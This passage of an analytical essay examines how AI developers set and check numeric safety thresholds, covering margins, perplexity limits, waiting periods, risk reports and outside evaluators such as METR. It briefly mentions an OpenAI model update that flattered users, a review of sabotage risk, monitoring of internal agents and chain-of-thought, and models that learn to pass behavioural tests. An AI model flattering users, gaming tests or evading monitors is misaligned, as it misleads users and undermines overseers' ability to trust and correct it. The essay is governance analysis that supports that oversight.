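The text is fairly good, since it combines a firm promise with an exact mark, though it should have said who may regrade answers and when. To check the company's conduct, the auditor gives all 400 answers to new graders who don't know the original grades. They agree that five of the 26 answers were harmless, but they also find seven harmful answers among the 374 that staff never reviewed:

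26 − 5 + 7 = 28 harmful answers, or 7 per cent

The model should have failed. The company also broke its written promise, because it knew about an easy trick and did nothing about it.

The cause is less certain. Notes from the launch meeting include the score of 4.5 per cent but not the testers' report. This suggests that managers thought a pass was enough, but they may have cared more about the launch date. The auditor looks at the company's previous model, which at first scored 5.5 per cent and drew no complaints from testers. The company postponed that launch by three weeks to bring the score down. In March, when it already had a passing score, it wasn't willing to postpone the launch to fix a known flaw. The auditor can reasonably conclude that the company probably went ahead because of the score. However, one earlier launch is weak evidence, and the March date may have been harder to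 move.

Someone who read only the public documents would have seen an exact pass mark and a score that met it, and would probably have credited the company for both.

### When the scorecard becomes the target

Goodhart's law also applies to scorecards. The easiest way for a company to improve its score for text is to rewrite the text, and the SaferAI researchers warn that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third of the twelve. Outsiders can't tell from a score for text whether that help made G42's practices safer or only taught the company what graders look for.

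A company could also raise its score in the White House study by publishing a page about work it already does. The public would learn something useful, but the work would be no safer. The Future of Life Institute gives credit for answering its survey. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) welcomed five companies' participation in the previous edition as a win for transparency. Five of the nine companies also answered in 2026, but xAI failed to respond for the first time since the first edition, so the credit doesn't persuade every company to answer.

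Scoring can also discourage openness. If scorers judge a company more harshly for publishing a failure, as xAI did on honesty, than for publishing nothing, companies will learn to publish less.

The institute kept 35 indicators from its previous edition, so readers can follow each company over time, but companies also know in advance what will earn credit. Scorers could keep these indicators and also pick a few of each company's promises at random every year, then ask for proof that the company had kept them. Companies could then no longer prepare only for the known indicators. They might respond by promising less, so scorers would still need to give credit for strong promises as well as for proof.

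## Can numbers be written so that they support the commitment?

A developer can write numbers that mostly support its commitments, though it can't rule out every way of evading them. It has to decide how far below the dangerous level to set each number, how many measures to use, what to do when a number conflicts with a principle, and how it may change the numbers later.

### A margin below the level of concern

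Every test has some error, so a pass mark set exactly at the level of concern will let through some models that exceed that level. In the earlier example, a model passed if fewer than 5 per cent of its answers to 400 prompts were harmful. A company with five models, each with a true rate of 6 per cent, had a 61 per cent chance that at least one would pass.

Suppose the developer now wants a model whose true rate is exactly 5 per cent to have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing. That model gives 400 × 0.05 = 20 harmful answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 4.36. About 5 per cent of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below its average:

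20 − 1.645 × 4.36 ≈ 12.8

The highest passing count is therefore 12, or 3 per cent. A model with a true rate of 6 per cent now passes about 0.5 per cent of the time, and the chance that at least one of five such models passes falls to about 2 per cent.

With this protection, a model with a true rate of 4 per cent, which is within the limit, would fail the test about 81 per cent of the time. If the developer used 4,000 prompts, it could raise the mark to about 4.4 per cent and keep the same protection, and the same model would pass more than 90 per cent of the time. A developer that finds its margin too strict can therefore shrink it by testing with more prompts.

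Sampling error is the easy part, because anyone can calculate it, unlike the growth between tests that Anthropic's old sixfold margin had to cover.

### Several measures that can disagree

Using several measures helps only if they have different weaknesses. OpenAI had several favourable figures for the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, but nearly all of them measured whether users liked the answers.

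The rule for combining measures matters too. Suppose a model refuses 99 per cent of plainly worded dangerous requests and 70 per cent of disguised ones. Its average is 84.5 per cent, so it would meet a target of 80 per cent on average but miss a target of 80 per cent on each test. Averaging lets a developer offset a serious weakness by improving a result that was already good.

Requiring a pass on every test produces more false alarms. If each of three independent tests wrongly fails a safe model 5 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^3 ≈ 14 per cent. Larger tests reduce false alarms without hiding a weak result on any one of them.

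### When the number and the principle disagree

xAI used its judgement to release a coding model that had failed its honesty mark. OpenAI's launch rules of May 2025 let staff use their judgement to block a model that had good scores. Both companies put judgement above the number, but only OpenAI's rule makes the safety commitment harder to escape.

The safest rule is therefore that a developer may not release a model that fails the test, and may release one that passes only if nobody has shown that it breaches the underlying principle. A test may be a poor fit for some kinds of model, as xAI thought MASK was for a coding tool. The developer can exempt those models before it sees their scores.

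The rule also has to specify who may object, what evidence is enough and who decides. Otherwise a manager can acknowledge the testers' concerns, call them minor and release the model anyway.

### Rules for changing the rules

Making every number permanent would be a mistake. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that research alone could take decades to produce mature risk management for AI. He wants companies to adopt rough if-then commitments early and keep improving them, much as they do with their products. He suggests that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions they list.

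That argument supports frequent changes, but it doesn't require a company to change a rule just as the rule is about to stop a launch. A developer could review its thresholds on fixed dates, give notice of each change and list every promise it is dropping. It could also keep the old text in force for any model already in training, except where the new rules are stricter. This last step would help the most, because a late loosening of the rules would not apply to the model that prompted it.

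The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic suggested at least yearly reviews of the criteria that determine which developers a federal law would cover.

Anthropic's own changes have been harder to follow. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its main version history didn't mention that it had dropped its 2023 promise to define the next safety level in advance. A marked-up PDF linked from the same page discussed the change, and Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated.

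### Pairing a risk with a control

Many frameworks have a number on only one side of an if-then commitment. xAI's limit of one restricted answer in 20 measured a safeguard, but it was the same for weak and strong models. Anthropic's acceleration threshold measures the pace of progress, but crossing it mostly requires the company to carry out projects rather than reach measurable levels of protection.

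Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose numerical thresholds for both risks and safeguards. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a hacking benchmark. A key control indicator is a measurable sign that the safeguards work, such as how often testers can jailbreak the model. Once the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator must meet its own. If it can't, the developer must pause development until it can.

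A risk tolerance, the most risk that the developer or preferably a regulator will accept, connects the risk threshold to the control threshold. Setting any two of the three determines the third.

Campos and colleagues give a fictional example. If a model scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the developer must maintain level 3 of RAND's five security levels. The aim is to keep the annual risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent.

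The probabilities that follow are invented to show how the parts fit together. Suppose the damage can happen only if someone steals the model:

yearly risk = P(theft) × P(major damage, given theft)

Experts estimate that a thief with this model would cause damage on that scale with a probability of 20 per cent. The chance of theft must then stay below 1% / 20% = 5 per cent a year. Auditors find that security level 3 holds it to 4 per cent:

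yearly risk = 4% × 20% = 0.8%

The developer may continue. Its next model scores 80 per cent on Cybench, and the experts raise their estimate of major damage to 40 per cent:

yearly risk = 4% × 40% = 1.6%

The same security is no longer enough. The developer must get the chance of theft below 2.5 per cent or stop.

Campos and colleagues advise companies to do most of this work before the final training run. A developer can use the amount of computing power it plans to use to forecast roughly how a model will score, and strong security takes a long time to build. Preparing early also means the developer chooses the thresholds before it has a launch date to meet.

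The middle estimate is the weak point. Campos and colleagues suggest getting it by surveying experts about, for example, which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. They acknowledge that it remains difficult to link test scores to real harm in this way. A developer could also bias the estimate in its own favour. If staff persuaded the experts to lower it from 40 to 24 per cent, the yearly risk would fall from 1.6 to 0.96 per cent, and the developer could continue without improving its security.

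Some control indicators are much easier to check. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026 that its central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a manager's decision to end the task. An outsider with access could check this by timing how long the output takes to stop.

### Should a risk limit settle the decision?

A developer could treat a limit such as a 1 per cent yearly chance of disaster as a binding rule, or as one consideration among several. The main reason to treat it only as a guide is that estimates of rare harms are poor, and experience can't settle them. To be 95 per cent sure from the record alone that the yearly chance was below 1 per cent, someone would need about 300 years without a disaster, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

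The estimate therefore has to come from a chain of judgements, and the errors accumulate. Suppose the chain has five steps and each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel:

typical overall error = a factor of 2^√5 ≈ 4.7

If the estimate is 0.5 per cent, the true figure could then easily be 0.1 per cent or 2.4 per cent. If a developer decided whether to release a model on that estimate alone, luck would play a large part. A binding limit also puts more pressure on the people who make the estimate. Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that he doesn't know how anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game.

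Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as a level that a developer should not exceed, and they compare it with aviation. The US regulator requires catastrophic failures to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers can't observe a rate that low in testing, so they calculate it from the failure rates of parts. A limit can therefore be useful even when nobody can measure the risk directly. But the calculation relies on aircraft parts' long service records, and no such records exist for the steps by which an AI system might cause a catastrophe.

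The better argument for a binding limit is that a company can always cite uncertainty as a reason to discount an estimate, so a number used only as a guide is weakest when the company most wants to go ahead. Promises without numbers have the same problem. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but outsiders can't tell how much evidence that would take.

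A one-way limit is a reasonable compromise. The project stops if the estimate is above the limit, but an estimate below it isn't enough to justify going ahead. The developer could also compare the upper end of its range with the limit. With an error factor of 4.7, it would need a best estimate below about 0.2 per cent to meet a limit of 1 per cent. This would hold back some safe models, but it would give the developer a reason to improve its evidence, since with a narrower range it could meet the limit with a higher best estimate.

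### A limit based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed a number for the whole industry to use. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits on development based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces of words or code. At each point it gives a probability to every possible next token. To calculate its perplexity, researchers take a text of N tokens that the model hasn't trained on and look at the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

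log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(token i, given the text before it)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

The table gives the log-perplexities from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The next two columns are calculated from them, assuming natural logarithms. The probability is a geometric mean, which matches the formula.

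| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token | Ability that Pachocki links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| Next window | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | About 50% | Unknown |

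Pachocki expects further transformative abilities in the next window but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not to cross it until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This scheme pairs a risk indicator, perplexity, with a control, the monitoring milestone. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date.

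A threshold based on perplexity would avoid much of the dispute over Anthropic's acceleration threshold. Perplexity measures the level a model has reached, so nobody has to agree on a normal rate of progress or work out how much of the speed-up came from AI. It also falls when developers find more efficient ways to train, so the threshold would capture improvements that a limit on computing power would miss.

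Perplexity's biggest gap is that it covers only pre-training. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning before answering makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made between the two releases.

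Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. OpenAI measured these on its own internal code, and other developers use different texts and different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same document equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 1,000 for each. One tokeniser splits the document into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250:

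log-perplexity with 1,000 tokens = 1,000 / 1,000 = 1.0

log-perplexity with 1,250 tokens = 1,000 / 1,250 = 0.8

A company close to a limit of 0.8 could move away from it by switching to longer tokens. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this. Agreeing on a shared text is harder, because developers might train on a public one, and someone trustworthy would have to hold a private one and run the test.

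A lower perplexity doesn't guarantee more correct answers. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 60 per cent in all ten cases. Another gives it 99 per cent in nine cases and 20 per cent in the tenth, where it gives a wrong token a higher probability. The second model's top choice is wrong more often, but its log-perplexity is 0.17, compared with 0.51 for the first. Pachocki argues that progress on perplexity has reliably brought new abilities, but he doesn't claim that it measures any particular skill. That is a reason to use perplexity as an early warning and to test for specific dangers separately.

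On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two broader principles, which InfoQ summarises. One would set a ceiling on how far superintelligent AI may exceed human abilities, and raise it as safety, security and alignment improve. The other, a familiar if-then commitment, would require developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before a model crosses each capability threshold. The ceiling goes further because it would limit even a perfectly aligned system, on the grounds that people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. Perplexity alone couldn't define the ceiling, since predicting text is only one way to compare a model with a person.

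### A waiting period before a model helps build its successor

In a proposal published the same day, Amodei calls for a legal waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The period would apply to frontier models "with significantly greater capabilities", and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may also extend its own 14-day trial over time.

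Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, modelled how much the waits would delay automation. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians from a very uncertain model. The estimates for the longer wait also assume, generously, that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model.

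The mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude remain once AI begins improving itself in earnest. On that assumption:

total waiting time at 14 days = 6 × 14 = 84 days

total waiting time at 60 to 90 days = 360 to 540 days

The actual delay would be shorter than the total wait, because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. Amodei defends the 14 days by arguing that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting on its successor. The wait also gives Anthropic practice in following such a rule.

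Safety research is exempt from the trial, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts. The line is often unclear. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably may make it safer, but it also makes it a more useful research assistant. Better tools for finding errors in training data can serve either purpose. A researcher could honestly label such a project safety work, and she has more reason to if the label lets her start two weeks earlier.

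Removing the exemption would do more harm than good, because it would delay work on security and alignment just when a new model needs it. Anthropic could instead narrow the exemption by listing the permitted kinds of work before training ends, logging every exempt project, and keeping the results out of the next model's training until the wait is over, unless they fix a safety problem.

### How the two proposals could fail

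The table applies the four routes of displacement to both proposals.

| Route | Perplexity limit | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Developers take a score on the permitted side as proof of safety, while reasoning makes their models more dangerous | Staff wait out the days without learning what the model can do |
| Favourable measurement | A company picks a tokeniser or text that gives a worse score | A company decides that a model isn't a significant advance, or that a project is safety work |
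| Rewriting | Developers loosen the milestone for going past the limit | Anthropic shortens or ends its experiment |
| Outweighing | Better prediction makes a better product, so each company gains by crossing first | A long wait could cost a company its lead if rivals don't wait |

Developers normally want the best perplexity score they can get, but a company near one of the table's limits would want its model to look worse than it is. Requiring the company to use the same measurement for the limit and for its internal training decisions would help, because staff need an accurate figure to decide which training methods work.

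The waiting period is harder to manipulate, because anyone can check whether 14 days have passed, but it measures only time, although its purpose is understanding. Anthropic could fix that by adding a control indicator, so that the wait lasts at least 14 days and ends only when staff have finished a stated list of safety tests. Amodei's legal version has a better change rule than the trial, because the company couldn't shorten the period itself. A law would also reduce the pressure from rivals if it covered all of them.

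## Who can check a developer's reading of its own numbers?

Employees, directors and outside reviewers can all check how a developer interprets its own numbers. The outside reviewers who worked with Anthropic or OpenAI in 2026 saw far more than outsiders had before, and one publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how close it was to a threshold. But they needed the developer's permission for access, they couldn't publish everything they saw, and none of them could stop a release.

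### The two people who decide at Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, internal experts draft a risk report, which explains how dangerous the company thinks its models are and whether the benefits justify that danger. Colleagues then look for weak arguments and missing evidence. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer read the draft and the criticism, and decide whether the assessment is good enough and what to do with the models.

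The scaling officer also proposes changes to the policy, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, and makes judgement calls about what the policy means. The current officer, Sam McCandlish, is a co-founder of Anthropic and presumably owns shares in it. Anthropic doesn't let anyone with a financial interest in the company serve as an external reviewer of its risk reports, so he would probably fail the independence test for people who only comment on his decisions. Someone in the company has to decide, and a co-founder knows its models well, but his position is a good reason for other people to check his reading of the numbers.

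After the two executives approve a report, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive it, along with the internal criticism and the decision. They have to approve a report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals' models already pose. The board also approves changes to the policy, after consulting the trust. A board can normally overrule or dismiss a chief executive, so Anthropic's directors could probably stop a release, but the policy doesn't make a release wait for them. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could require the board's approval before it deploys any model above a certain level of capability, which would be a relatively small burden on the company.

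### Committees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence about a model and advises on whether its safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive, or someone he chooses, can accept or reject that advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that this committee would be able to halt a release even if the model was within the company's own risk thresholds. That power is useful when a model has acceptable scores but the people who tested it think it is unsafe. But the directors can use it only if they hear about the problem in time. With the flattering GPT-4o update, the testers' doubts may not have reached the formal launch review.

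Google DeepMind's framework is less specific about who decides. In the February 2025 version, a model that reaches the alert threshold on an early-warning test triggers a response plan, which "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve. The framework lists three councils as examples but doesn't assign the final decision to any one of them. An outsider who disagreed with a decision would have trouble finding out who made it.

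### How staff can report a breach

Anthropic's employees can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report, and the options must include the scaling officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to him. If the complaint concerns the scaling officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and to protect the employee from retaliation. Every quarter it updates the board on the reports, including any it couldn't substantiate.

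The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of an employer, to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI directs employees to its general policy on raising concerns and promises to investigate possible violations.

These channels suit breaches that an employee can state as a fact, such as a test that nobody ran. It is harder to report a colleague for reading an ambiguous result too generously, because the colleague can answer that the policy left the interpretation to their judgement.

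### What a risk report reveals

In a risk report, Anthropic has to set out its evidence, safeguards and reasons for continuing, which gives outsiders specific claims to dispute. The company must also list any public roadmap goals it missed.

The reports also cover some models that the public can't use. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, cites the August 2026 edition, in which an internal system called Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent. Without that edition, outsiders would have had to judge Anthropic's progress from its older models.

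But the company writes the report itself. GovAI points out that Anthropic sets its own safety goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact, and calls this "grading its own homework". GovAI also describes Anthropic's argument that its earlier policy gave it an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could have forced it to adopt very expensive safeguards or even to pause. The current policy reduces that incentive by requiring less, but this also means that an honest reading has less effect on what the company does.

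About once a year, Anthropic pays for an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. The reviewer can tell whether a risk report came out on time, but the review doesn't cover whether the report's conclusions were right.

### When reviews arrive

A fuller kind of outside review covers the conclusions. The reviewer receives a private version of the risk report and comments on whether the evidence is sufficient, the reasoning is sound, and Anthropic's redactions in the public version are justified. Anthropic has to consult the board on its choice of reviewer and get the trust's approval.

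The timetable means that the review usually can't affect the decision. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewer within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the two executives have already approved the report:

latest publication on that timetable = 7 + 30 = 37 days after the board receives the report

METR's reviews of the sections on automated research took longer. It published its review of the February 2026 report on 8 May and its review of the August report on 5 November, at least 66 days after the report came out. In between, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. According to METR's *Updates*, METR had evaluated the model before its release, so outsiders had some chance to find problems in time. But METR's review of Anthropic's argument about its pace of research came too late for that launch.

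Anthropic says it will try to work towards having outside reviews finished before the board and the trust see a report, and that it may require this later. This timing would help more than any change to what the reviewers write, because the directors would read the company's argument alongside an independent criticism of it.

### A disagreement about "less than 2"

The clearest disagreement between a reviewer and a developer concerns Anthropic's public statement in August that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of 2. Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

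METR, which had read both versions and thought the company might already have crossed its threshold, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible as a best estimate, but it left out the uncertainty, which mattered more to readers than the estimate itself because the estimate was so close to the threshold.

Under the July version of the policy, at least 200 employees should have been able to read the unredacted report and notice the same gap. It isn't clear that they could have reported it as a breach. In the policy, Anthropic says it intends its reports to be "direct, candid, and informative", and a manager could reply that a true sentence met that standard. As a reviewer, METR could object to a misleading sentence without showing that it broke a rule.

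METR's critical review of the February report revealed a different weakness. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that Anthropic hadn't asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in the report. Anthropic had instead summarised private evidence, including internal tests of research ability and a staff survey. METR saw some of this evidence through other projects but didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

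The duty to disclose redactions doesn't cover evidence that Anthropic never puts in the report. A reviewer can still complain that the report gives too little information, as METR did, but ordinary readers won't see any blacked-out text showing that something is missing.

### What METR saw in eleven weeks

A reviewer who relies on the developer's report can examine only the evidence the developer thought to include. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic showed it a draft of an internal critique and five passages missing from the public version of the report, and answered more than two dozen questions. That is generous for a document review, but METR was still working mainly from Anthropic's account of its own evidence.

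METR's study of Anthropic's pace of progress went much further. It ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's report. METR examined measurements from both main stages of training, the computing power used for each area, and benchmark scores for internal models. It also read Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was helping, saw forecasts for future models, and interviewed staff.

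The forecasts matter especially because Anthropic later declared its threshold met based on what it expected from future models. METR may therefore have seen some of the evidence for that declaration, evidence that no one else outside the company could examine. But METR finished its work 12 days before the declaration, so it can't have reviewed the final decision.

With this access, METR could do its own calculations instead of judging whether Anthropic's sounded reasonable. It could also include Anthropic's unreleased models.

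### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information before publication, and METR says it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

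thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the losses included the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders can't examine why METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck in the next year, although those reasons matter a great deal for what happens next. METR wrote that the public "must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal".

McCandlish defended the redactions in his statement, which ETV Bharat reprinted. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive. He said publishing them might give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though the company was still weighing it.

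The argument about a roadmap is strong. If Anthropic had found a way to train models with half the computing power, publishing the method to prove that progress was accelerating would accelerate it further. But the same redaction would also protect Anthropic's profits, so an outsider can't tell which reason was decisive. Anthropic could reduce this doubt by letting a second evaluator read the full report and publish whether it agreed with METR. It could also promise to release the redacted passages after a year or two, when the methods would be less useful to rivals.

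Before the assessment came out, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, had made a broader case for publishing evidence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She worries that people are discussing how to verify and audit safety claims before there are claims precise enough to verify. The science of how humans might lose control of AI is young, and a model's good score on a behavioural test may only show that it learned in training to do well on that test. She argues that without an established method for interpreting the evidence, people can't develop safety standards by relying on judgements they can't inspect.

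Her argument applies well to METR's study, because METR thought much of the redacted evidence could support more than one interpretation. An auditor can report in a sentence whether a company's accounts add up, but when experts could reasonably disagree about the result, it helps to have many of them look.

### Evaluators with desks at the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with nearly the same access as an employee, so doesn't have to wait for the developer to finish a report. In his essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to bringing in embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

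Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started work under the new arrangement, which is separate from the eleven-week study. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They couldn't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

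Anthropic can't veto what METR concludes about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted material. These terms came after difficult negotiations. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they were worried about their trade secrets.

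That fear has some basis, because an evaluator who works with several developers would be an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

Anthropic's other evaluators get less. The company is developing three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Right to publish |
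|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but with redactions that the evaluator can challenge |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

METR is at the third level. SecureBio is at the first, although it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, where an error could be especially dangerous. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review. Anthropic was also working on a partnership with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

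OpenAI had tried something similar before Altman made his pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could study internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and their devices never left the building.

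The two evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. They couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted, so readers couldn't tell whether the summary was nearly complete or missing its most worrying findings. This leaves them worse off than METR's readers, who know to be cautious because METR tells them that Anthropic removed most of the best evidence. Both of OpenAI's evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

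By early December, Anthropic had put a good part of its promise into practice. In a commentary on Amodei's second essay, thezvi credited the developers with letting evaluators in but argued that they were withholding some of the employee-like access they had promised, to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic's exclusion of its model architecture supports this view, since many of its technical employees presumably need to know it. OpenAI's best-documented arrangement is its summer pilot, which gave two accompanied visitors three weeks of access, far less than employees have.

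### Who chooses the evaluator

A developer that chooses its own evaluator could influence the answer without ever touching the report. Suppose three qualified organisations would give different estimates of Anthropic's speed-up from the same data. Their estimates follow a bell curve around 1.9, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the company can guess which organisation will give the lowest. On average, the lowest of three such estimates is about 0.85 standard deviations below the middle:

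expected lowest estimate = 1.9 − 0.85 × 0.3 ≈ 1.6

Every organisation would have reported its honest opinion, but the public would see a figure well below 2. After METR criticised Anthropic's February report, Anthropic gave it much deeper access in August, which is some evidence that Anthropic hasn't done this.

METR has less financial reason to please developers than a commercial auditor would. It says on its *Featured Research* page that it takes no compensation for risk assessments, apart from free use of the developers' models. It also announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could lose any one developer's goodwill without running short of money. But METR can't assess a company's internal models unless the company invites it, so it has a reason to be tactful if it wants to be invited back.

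A joint review in early 2026 reduced this dependence a little. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and examine non-public evidence about how the companies controlled their AI agents. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control over the report. A company that refuses to join a joint review is easier to notice than one that never arranges its own.

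The table compares the main checks. "Raw results" means test data and records, as opposed to a summary written by the developer.

| Check | Does the checker see raw results? | Can it publish? | Can it stop a release? | Who appoints or pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and scaling officer | Yes | Yes, and they approve the risk report | Yes | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | They receive the risk report and internal criticism | The policy gives them no separate right | By withholding approval when the case relies on rivals' risks; otherwise only through the board's general powers | The trust helps choose the directors |
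| OpenAI's board committee | It can ask for information | No stated duty to publish | Yes | OpenAI's board |
| Anthropic employees who report a breach | Some do | They may raise safety concerns publicly | No | Anthropic |
| Outside reviewer of an Anthropic risk report | Mainly the private report | Yes, except confidential information | No | Anthropic chooses, with the trust's approval |
| METR's eleven-week study at Anthropic | Yes, a wide range | Its conclusions, but little of the best evidence | No | Anthropic invited METR, which took no payment |
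| METR as embedded evaluator at Anthropic | Yes, with some exclusions | Yes, with redactions it can challenge | No | Anthropic chose METR, which takes no payment for risk assessments |
| METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI | Code, documents and some staff | A broad summary | No | OpenAI agreed to admit them |

Giving evaluators a veto would fill the most obvious gap in the table, but six people from a nonprofit could then block a product that millions of customers were waiting for. Nobody has elected these evaluators or established how often they are wrong. Developers would also have a much stronger motive to choose evaluators who rarely object.

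A developer could give evaluators some influence over when a model is released without giving them the final decision. It could agree not to release the model until an evaluator has seen the raw results and sent a written opinion to the board, with a limit of perhaps two weeks so that a slow evaluator couldn't block the release indefinitely. The directors could still approve the release against the evaluator's advice, but they would know what the advice was, and the evaluator could later publish that it had warned them.

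## What do laws add to voluntary commitments?

Laws can penalise a developer for breaking its own commitments, and some require it to make commitments. Most let the developer choose its own thresholds. The clearest example is SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026 and lets the state enforce a framework that the company wrote itself.

### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

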